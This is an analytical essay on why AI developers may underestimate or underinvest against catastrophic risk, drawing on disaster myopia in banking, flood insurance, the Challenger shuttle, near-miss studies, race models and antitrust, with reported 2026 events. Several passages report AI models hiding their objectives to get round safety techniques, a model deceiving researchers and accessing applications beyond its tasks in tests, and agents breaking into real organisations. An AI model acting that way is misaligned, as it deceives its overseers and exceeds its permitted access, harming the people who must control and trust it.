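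Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, traced the banks' confidence to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example (the availability heuristic), so a disaster seems less likely as memories fade. Because their attention is limited, they also treat a probability as zero once it seems low enough. Together, these habits produce disaster myopia, in which the risk seems to shrink with each quiet year until people ignore it, even if the real danger has stayed the same or grown.

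Lenders to foreign governments are prone to this mistake because losses are rare for a long time and then arrive all at once. US investors bought about 800 foreign bond issues in the 1920s, and no major default occurred that decade. By 1937, 84% of the bonds were in some degree of default. Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered this had gone, and the rest could argue that the International Monetary Fund had since made the world safer. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank lost 0.29% on its foreign loans and 0.70% on its domestic ones, so its own record made foreign lending look safer. Interest rates on loans to Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay between 1976 and 1980 implied that lenders thought default was becoming less likely, although those countries were heading for a crisis.

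The people who made the loans also had little reason to find out how large the risk was. Their pay depended on the current year's lending, and many would be working somewhere else by the time a loan failed. If a disaster has a 0.33% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 98% chance of leaving before it happens. Such a manager could ignore the risk even if they knew it exactly, and is unlikely to pay for research that would reveal it.

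This argument is weaker for the heads of AI companies than for bankers, because founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic and expect to stay for a long time. It applies better to the managers below them who decide whether a product is ready, since staff often move between AI companies.

Senior bankers let the lending continue partly because they thought they could get out in time. Citibank told its shareholders in 1981 that short-term loans let it adjust when conditions changed. One bank can get out that way, but when every bank tries, the borrower cannot repay any of them. An AI developer that plans to slow down once its models look dangerous is making a similar bet, and has less reason to study the danger in the meantime. The developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded or undo what an escaped agent has done.

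Guttentag and Herring admit that no definitive test for disaster myopia is possible. A bank that lost money may have taken a reasonable risk and been unlucky, or may have seen the danger and expected its government to step in. The bankers also differ from AI developers in an important way, because their industry had been through an earlier disaster, even if they had forgotten it. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people have to judge the risk without a past example.

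### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has operated for ten years without a disaster. Even if the yearly chance had been 26% all along, it would have had a 5% chance of getting through the decade safely, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. A statistician could therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 26%. For n quiet years the upper limit is

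1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly chance consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 900 | 0.33% |

It would take about 900 quiet years to show that the $900 billion developer had really brought its risk down to 0.33%.

Ten years without a rare disaster should change a careful person's estimate of its probability very little. Someone who initially thought yearly chances of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely would then put 52% on the lower figure and 48% on the higher, and their average estimate would fall from 0.55% to 0.53%. Cutting the estimate to a ninth after ten such years would be far too large a change.

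Records are also useful for estimating risk only if conditions stay the same. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods about once in 25 years. If the climate and the land don't change, a few centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk. Economies change too much between crises for their records to be as useful, and AI changes even faster. A developer that replaces its models several times a year has almost no record for the one it is about to release. People can sometimes estimate a risk without a record if they understand how something works, as with a coin toss, but nobody understands large AI models that well.

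### Flood insurance

American homeowners have much better information about floods than anyone has about AI disasters. Most towns have decades of flood records, and public maps show the risk to each property, so homeowners learn almost nothing new from another flood. The federal government also sets the price of flood insurance and doesn't raise it for a home that has just flooded. Another flood therefore shouldn't much affect who buys insurance.

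Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested this with 18 years of data on American flood insurance and 643 floods that the president declared disasters. Whether a town floods in a given year is largely chance, so the timing works like an experiment. The number of policies in flooded towns rose by as much as 9% and then fell steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. A simulation of homeowners who learned sensibly from 50 years of floods could not reproduce that rise and fall.

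Insurance may have fallen back after a flood because residents forgot, or because people who remembered it moved away. Gallagher could not fully separate the two explanations, because the data showed only totals for each town. But insurance fell back faster in towns with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers played a part. This is a concern for fast-growing companies, where most employees may have joined after the last serious scare.

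The study is strong evidence about households, but companies may handle risk better because they can hire people to think about it full time. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* argues that companies also often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes. It describes a choice between a sure cost now and a small chance of a much larger loss later. An AI developer considering another month of tests faces the same choice.

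### The shuttle's safety record

NASA's managers badly misjudged the danger of shuttle flights, even though the agency had plenty of specialists. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

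The managers' figure had no basis in the record of earlier rockets. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature designs and special care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. Officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

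*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. The 24 successes before it gave managers little evidence about the risk, since a shuttle with a 1-in-100 chance of failure per flight would get through 24 flights 79% of the time. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

Feynman's more useful point was that NASA had better evidence of the risk than its count of successful flights. If the risk really had been 1 in 100,000, flights would have gone almost perfectly, but on several earlier flights hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in the rocket boosters and eroded the seals. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so Feynman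 took the erosion as proof that nobody understood what was happening.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. His account does not establish which, and it is similarly hard to tell whether AI companies believe what they say about risk in public.

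### Lucky escapes

People often don't become more careful after a near miss, though they should if near misses are better evidence of risk than a clean record. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss that only luck had kept from failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

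In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer while still accepting much the same odds, so asking them for a probability would not have revealed the problem.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from underestimating a risk after a near miss. In a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, summarised by Newswise, people who had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance than others, and some bought none. People who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate when another approached. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same choices as the public.

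*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more care when they saw it as one that almost did. The results held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found in experiments on hurricane warnings that people felt more optimistic and did less to protect themselves when an earlier near miss had left no obvious damage.

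These experiments mostly ask people what they would do, and behaviour in a real emergency can differ. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina, and when the second came, researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made people ignore the warnings.

Peter Madsen and colleagues examined problems on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. According to ScienceBlog, NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

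The test intrusions of 2026 were the kind of near miss people find easiest to dismiss, because the models broke into real organisations but did little lasting damage. A developer could take them as a sign that it can contain its mistakes, or it could ask, as Feynman did about the seals, why something happened that the designers hadn't expected.

### What AI developers say about the danger

The leading AI developers talk about catastrophe constantly, unlike the bankers of the 1970s or NASA's managers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. The company also told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment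 "may decline as a result".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at 10% to 25%. In the 2023 interview that made the figure famous, he spoke of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which need not mean extinction, although Nolan describes the figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years would be about 0.5% a year, so someone who believes that estimate is not treating the risk as zero.

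*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many of the industry's top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and many insiders expect one within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it runs scenario exercises to prepare for a range of circumstances and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

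The simple form of disaster myopia, in which nobody thinks about the disaster at all, describes these companies poorly. But a founder can believe that AI is very dangerous and still underestimate the danger from their own company. If five developers together created a 10% risk, and each believed it was responsible for a tenth of that risk, their estimates would add up to only half of it. Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's problems, along with the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. In a young industry, the people who start companies tend to be those most optimistic about what they can achieve, and perhaps about what they can control.

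Low spending on care could therefore have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause of low spending | How the developer would probably behave | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It does not see the risk | It accepts unlimited liability cheaply, because it expects never to pay | Outside inspections and compulsory precautions |
| It sees the risk but would bear little of the harm | It asks for limits on its liability and spends only what its own losses justify | Strict liability, compulsory insurance or risk-based fees |
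| It talks about the risk but does not budget for it | Its warnings grow more serious while its spending stays the same | Published spending figures that outsiders can check |

In the worked example, a developer that underestimates the risk ninefold spends nothing on prevention. If it were liable for the whole $10 trillion and able to pay it, it would spend $2.3 billion a year. If it estimated the risk correctly but its liability stayed the same, it would spend $2 billion a year. With both changes, it would spend $9 billion a year.

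The evidence fits the second cause best. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass deaths, and the published contracts cap what customers can claim. A company sure it would never cause a disaster would have less reason to seek these limits. This isn't conclusive, because a company confident in its product may still fear groundless lawsuits.

It is harder to tell whether developers' budgets match their warnings. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing, but the estimate covers a single week, so outsiders cannot see whether the share rises when its executives become more worried. The planning Curi describes is mainly to educate members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the laws that would follow a disaster. That planning is not aimed at prevention, though the same companies may be doing a great deal of prevention that Curi's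 sources did not discuss.

Public statements about risk can also serve purposes besides honesty. NASA had reason to play down the shuttle's risk to the politicians who paid for it. An AI developer may gain from playing up its risks, because a warning in a prospectus protects it from shareholders' lawsuits and talk of danger makes its product sound powerful. The private statements reported by Curi are better evidence of what people believe, but the sources are anonymous. Even sincere belief in the risk may not be enough to make a developer cautious, since the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments who felt safer had not necessarily changed their estimates of the odds.

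### Whether investors and insurers underestimate it instead

A developer that takes the risk seriously still needs money from investors who may not. Investors who ignore disasters will see extra testing as waste. In principle, a share price could show whether investors are ignoring them. Suppose a company expects to earn $30 billion next year and its profits will grow by 5% a year. An investor who wants a 10% return would value it at $600 billion. A 0.33% yearly chance of losing everything should lower that to about $563 billion, and a 1% chance to about $500 billion. But investors disagree about the growth of AI companies by far more than this, so an outsider can't tell from the price whether they have allowed for a disaster.

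Investors can also ignore extinction without making a mistake, because their shares would be worthless to them whichever company they had bought. A sensible investor should count only the losses they would survive.

Insurers have shown disaster myopia before. Until 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion. Many then tried to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share insurers' losses from future attacks.

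In 2026 some insurers are doing the opposite with AI and have begun to exclude it from coverage before any catastrophe has happened. Guttentag and Herring's theory predicts that this caution could fade if several years pass without a large claim. Insurers that want more business could then drop their exclusions and cut their prices, though a few quiet years would give them almost no information about the risk.

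### Disasters that are too easy to imagine

The availability heuristic can also make people too afraid. A disaster that is easy to picture seems likely even if it has never happened, and films and novels have made rogue machines easy to picture. The American Economic Association (2016), summarizing Gallagher's flood study, notes that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes neglect them entirely, and that media coverage has an outsize effect.

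In Gallagher's data, when a town flooded, other towns that received the same local television stations also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large as the flooded town's. The increase in these towns was no smaller when the flooded town's history of floods was very different from their own, so people were probably reacting more to the news coverage itself than to what it told them about their own risk. Some may have bought more insurance than they needed, especially as most paid 30% to 40% more than their expected losses.

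People may react more strongly to imagined disasters than to real ones. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* found stronger reactions among survey respondents asked to imagine a hurricane than among people who had lived through one. Anyone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe can only imagine the event. People who study the danger for a living may also have chosen the work because they were already worried. In the forecasting tournament where AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at about 3%, people with strong forecasting records put it at about 0.4%.

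As long as developers can lose so little, overestimating the risk would do less damage than underestimating it. If the $900 billion developer believed the risk was nine times its true size, it would spend $8 billion a year, close to the $9 billion that would be best for society, because the overestimate would nearly offset its limited liability. This benefit disappears if the overestimate leads the developer to abandon a system that would do more good than harm.

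Near misses could help show whether people are overestimating or underestimating the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and that there are 50 near misses for every disaster, as in the earlier example. The forecaster should then expect a near miss about every two years. Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising, since the chance of that is 90%. Ten years without a near miss would have a chance of only about 0.7%, so it would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. If near misses came every month, the estimate would almost certainly be too low. This test works only if developers report near misses, and the ratio of 50 to one is a guess.

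Changes in people's estimates can also help distinguish forgetting from being misled by vivid stories. If people are forgetting, their estimates should drift down during quiet periods even though nothing relevant has changed. Vivid stories should instead make estimates jump after heavy news coverage, whatever the news was about, and then fall back.

Very high risk estimates are the easiest to check. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a major incident within a year is equally likely to be 80%, if the insiders who expect one are right, or 10%, if they are wrong. If no such incident has happened by October 2027, that person's confidence in the insiders should fall from 50% to 18%. But that year without an incident would be almost no evidence about whether the yearly chance of a much larger disaster is 1% or a ninth of that.

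## Competitive pressure to release

A developer can judge the danger correctly, expect to pay for part of any damage, and still release a model too soon because a rival is about to launch. Testing takes time, and customers can switch to a competitor in the meantime.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion of yearly sales tests a new model for an extra month, at a cost of $200 million in staff and computing. If 6% of that month's sales go to a rival that launched first, the developer loses another $250 million, so each dollar of testing costs it $2.25 in all. In the worked example, a $900 billion company facing that price chooses

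x = √(0.01 × 900 / 2.25) − 1 = 1.

The company spends $1 billion a year on care, half of what it would spend if care did not reduce its sales, and the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5% instead of 0.33%. Spending a second billion would lower its expected losses by $1.5 billion but cost it $2.25 billion, including lost sales. Even a company that had to pay for the whole $10 trillion disaster, and could, would spend $5.7 billion a year, compared with $9 billion if it lost no sales.

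Most sales that a developer loses by delaying a release go to its rival, so society loses nothing from them. The socially optimal spending on care therefore stays close to $9 billion a year, however fierce the competition. It falls a little because customers wait longer for a better product, and delaying a model that helps find medicines could lead to more deaths.

Business customers move quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within about two weeks it accounted for roughly 13% of business spending on AI, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to figures from the expense-management company Ramp (IT之家, *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型*, 2026). On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between companies' models, Anthropic had more than half of the traffic from January to June. By the first week of September it had about 35% and OpenAI about 65% (潘, *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额*,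 2026). OpenRouter's users can switch far more easily than a bank can, so these shares overstate how fast the whole market moves. Customers who leave within two weeks can return just as fast, so a short delay does a developer less damage than it appears to on launch day.

### A race with one winner

The best-known model of this pressure comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

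1. Each team has a capability, a number that chance picks between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

In the model by Armstrong et al., a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A start-up that would collapse if it came second has an e close to 1.

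Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.2, with a 50% chance of disaster. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.2, its score rises to 0.5 and it wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. The stronger team then has a reason to cut its own safety. The solution to the model is the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

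The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting someone else win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

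s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the care each one takes.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. A team's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The second team can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

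The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
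| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

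The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a team that can see a rival just behind it has to cut its precautions to stay in front. AI developers are closest to the bottom row, since they publish test scores and anyone can try a rival's model on the day it comes out. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). With leads that small, the model predicts little caution.

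The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI companies. The model also leaves out courts, insurers and customers, and it assumes every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage, although a more reliable AI system is often easier to sell. Its most doubtful assumption is that the race ends when one team wins. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies entering a market later often do better than the pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If coming second is only a temporary setback, e is low, and at e = 0 every team in the model chooses complete safety.

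### When rivals can cooperate

In a race like this, all the developers might prefer to be more careful if the others were too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call this a collective action problem and set out when it can be solved. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both test thoroughly and $5 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $12 billion and the careful one earns $2 billion. Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $5 billion each instead of $10 billion.

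Now suppose regulators or courts charge any company that rushes $2.5 billion. Let p be the probability that the other company will be careful. Care pays better if

10p + 2(1 − p) > 9.5p + 2.5(1 − p),

which means p must be above 50%. At a charge of more than $3 billion, care pays better even for a company that is certain its rival will rush. A smaller charge works only between companies that trust each other.

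Askell and her co-authors name five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, the p in the example. The other four are a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that rushes alone, and a worse result when everyone rushes. A close race weakens several of these at once, because a company just behind the leader has the most to gain by breaking its word.

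A developer that shows it has kept a promise gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs, and one caught cheating gives them a reason to stop. Developers release several models a year, so each has many chances to reward or punish the others. But repeated releases no longer encourage them to keep their promises if one developer expects its next model to put it permanently ahead.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for much more of the harm they cause. This suggests that the remedies in earlier sections would also reduce the pressure on AI developers to race. But the remedies would have to apply to every competitor, because a charge on one company alone would put it further behind.

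If developers agreed to slow down together and stopped losing sales to one another, each $900 billion company in the worked example would go back to spending $2 billion on prevention instead of $1 billion. It would still ignore most of the harm to everyone else. Spending would rise further only if the agreement also made each company count the damage its accidents do to the other developers, through shared liability or the reputation of the whole industry.

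### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers make many of their safety promises in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Several of the best-known promises take into account what competitors do.

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In 2024 it added that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set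 the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The new version kept a narrower promise to consider a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

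OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both companies reason that a safeguard achieves little once a rival has released something equally dangerous without one. This makes sense for misuse, because a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents few attacks if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model. It makes much less sense for accidents, so a clause limited to misuse would be easier to defend. If weaker precautions raise the yearly chance that a developer's agents escape and cause a disaster from 0.33% to 0.5%, the risk to the world rises by about the same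 amount whether the rival is careful or reckless.

In its 2018 charter, which Askell and her co-authors cite, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might trigger the promise. No outside body has the power to decide whether anyone has met that condition, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard in late 2026.

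Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that delaying models for safety reasons can make it lose its competitive position. The warning is good evidence that the company thinks delay hurts its business. But it can also make delay easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to complain when Anthropic holds a model back.

The pressure was plain in September. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. About a week later, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its stock-market listing to counter Astra's momentum, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times and based on three unnamed sources. IT之家 adds that the company was still assessing the model's safety during these discussions,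 and that some investors were reconsidering its position as the leading seller of AI to businesses. Considering a release doesn't mean Anthropic was rushing one, but it had reopened the question after only a couple of weeks of a rival's success.

### Models that developers held back

A decision by OpenAI in late 2026 suggests that competition does not always lead developers to release a model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but at the end of September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

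Customers would have noticed most of these faults. A company that gives an agent access to its email and accounts doesn't want it opening other applications without permission or lying about its work, so ordinary commercial caution could explain much of the decision. The same faults could matter in a catastrophe, since an agent that deceives its developer is harder to stop. Commercial and public interests coincided here, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that pleased its customers but gave expert help to someone making a pathogen.

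Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI less than its expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra would suggest. Gangwar describes that improvement as major, especially on tasks without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and already taking customers from Anthropic, and OpenAI had launched two other models the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic's decision is better evidence that a developer will accept a delay its customers did not ask for. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, to start pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic intends to use the time to protect the new models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend.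 The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay.

Few customers would have seen any difference if training had begun on time. Anthropic does gain from better alignment, which will make its product more reliable, and from better security, since stolen weights would help its competitors. But neither gain required a public delay at that moment. According to Constantin, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model in research on future ones,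 which slows the company down in a way customers never see.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" but gave no figure for the cost. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were running at about $33 billion a year, and they have probably grown since. If the new generation would raise sales by a fifth, six weeks without it would cost about $760 million. In the worked example, spending that much on extra care, on top of the usual $2 billion, would lower the yearly chance of disaster from 0.33% to 0.27%. The $900 billion company's expected losses would fall by about $600 million, slightly less than the delay would cost it, while society's expected harm would fall by $6.7 billion. A little conscience or a small gain in reputation would be enough to justify such a delay. The true cost would be higher if customers who left during those weeks did not return.

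The timing also made the delay easier. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. A company that has just raised that much can withstand a delay better than one that still needs investors, and announcing the delay a month earlier might have lowered the offering price.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training earlier, after their agents' break-ins over the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter calling for slower progress. An anonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI welcomed the pauses but hoped the companies would act before an incident next time. Anthropic came closer to that with the November delay, which it announced without a new failure of its own, though the summer's events had clearly influenced Amodei.

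Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivalry can also make companies more careful. The essay describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits, recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then copy the practices. If each dollar spent on safety brought the $900 billion developer 25 cents in benefits, it would spend about $2.5 billion a year instead of $2 billion. Competition for scarce researchers probably does spread practices that they can see and care about. But the evidence is an account of recruiting by Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

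Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of Amodei's call for a slower race for a related reason. Anthropic was winning when he made it, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. A leader gains if everyone else slows down, because its lead lasts longer. But a rule that slowed all developers could still reduce the danger, whatever its proposer's motives.

### Agreements to slow down

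Developers that want to slow down together must comply with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or on limits to what they sell. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company SpaceXAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. On 18 September 2026, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement.

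The subscribers will need evidence that the companies actually agreed. Similar public statements are not enough, because competitors may legally hold the same opinion or copy one another. But a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the loss, so even a weak suit gives lawyers a reason to keep rivals' executives apart. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, does not take this risk.

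Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Antitrust officials also have reason to distrust cooperation that companies say is for the public good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay fitting cleaner equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. A pact on AI safety could similarly let developers agree on the lowest level of care that all of them would accept.

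In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

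The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Sharing methods for testing models, or hiring the same outside inspectors, is fairly safe legally and lowers the cost of taking care. An agreement on release dates or a limit on computing power would do more to stop a race, because a careful company would no longer lose sales to its rivals, but it is also much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Altman is therefore right about much safety research, but Amodei is right about release dates and computing limits, where competition does the most damage.

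A law that bound every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. In November Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and inspectors inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and block models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has already begun to admit such inspectors.

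Inspectors would also help with the trust problem, because each developer could learn whether its rivals were keeping their word. But in the race model, teams become more reckless when they learn how capable their rivals are. An inspector could avoid this by telling other companies only that a developer had done the required tests.

An American law would not cover foreign developers, and IT之家 lists competition from open-source companies, especially Chinese ones, among the pressures on American firms. The best Chinese models were some months behind American ones in late 2026. American developers acting together could use up to that much time for testing before a Chinese company caught up, while a developer acting alone can use only its lead over the next American one. Amodei therefore ends his plan with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, though he accepts that it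 would be hard to check whether each side was complying.
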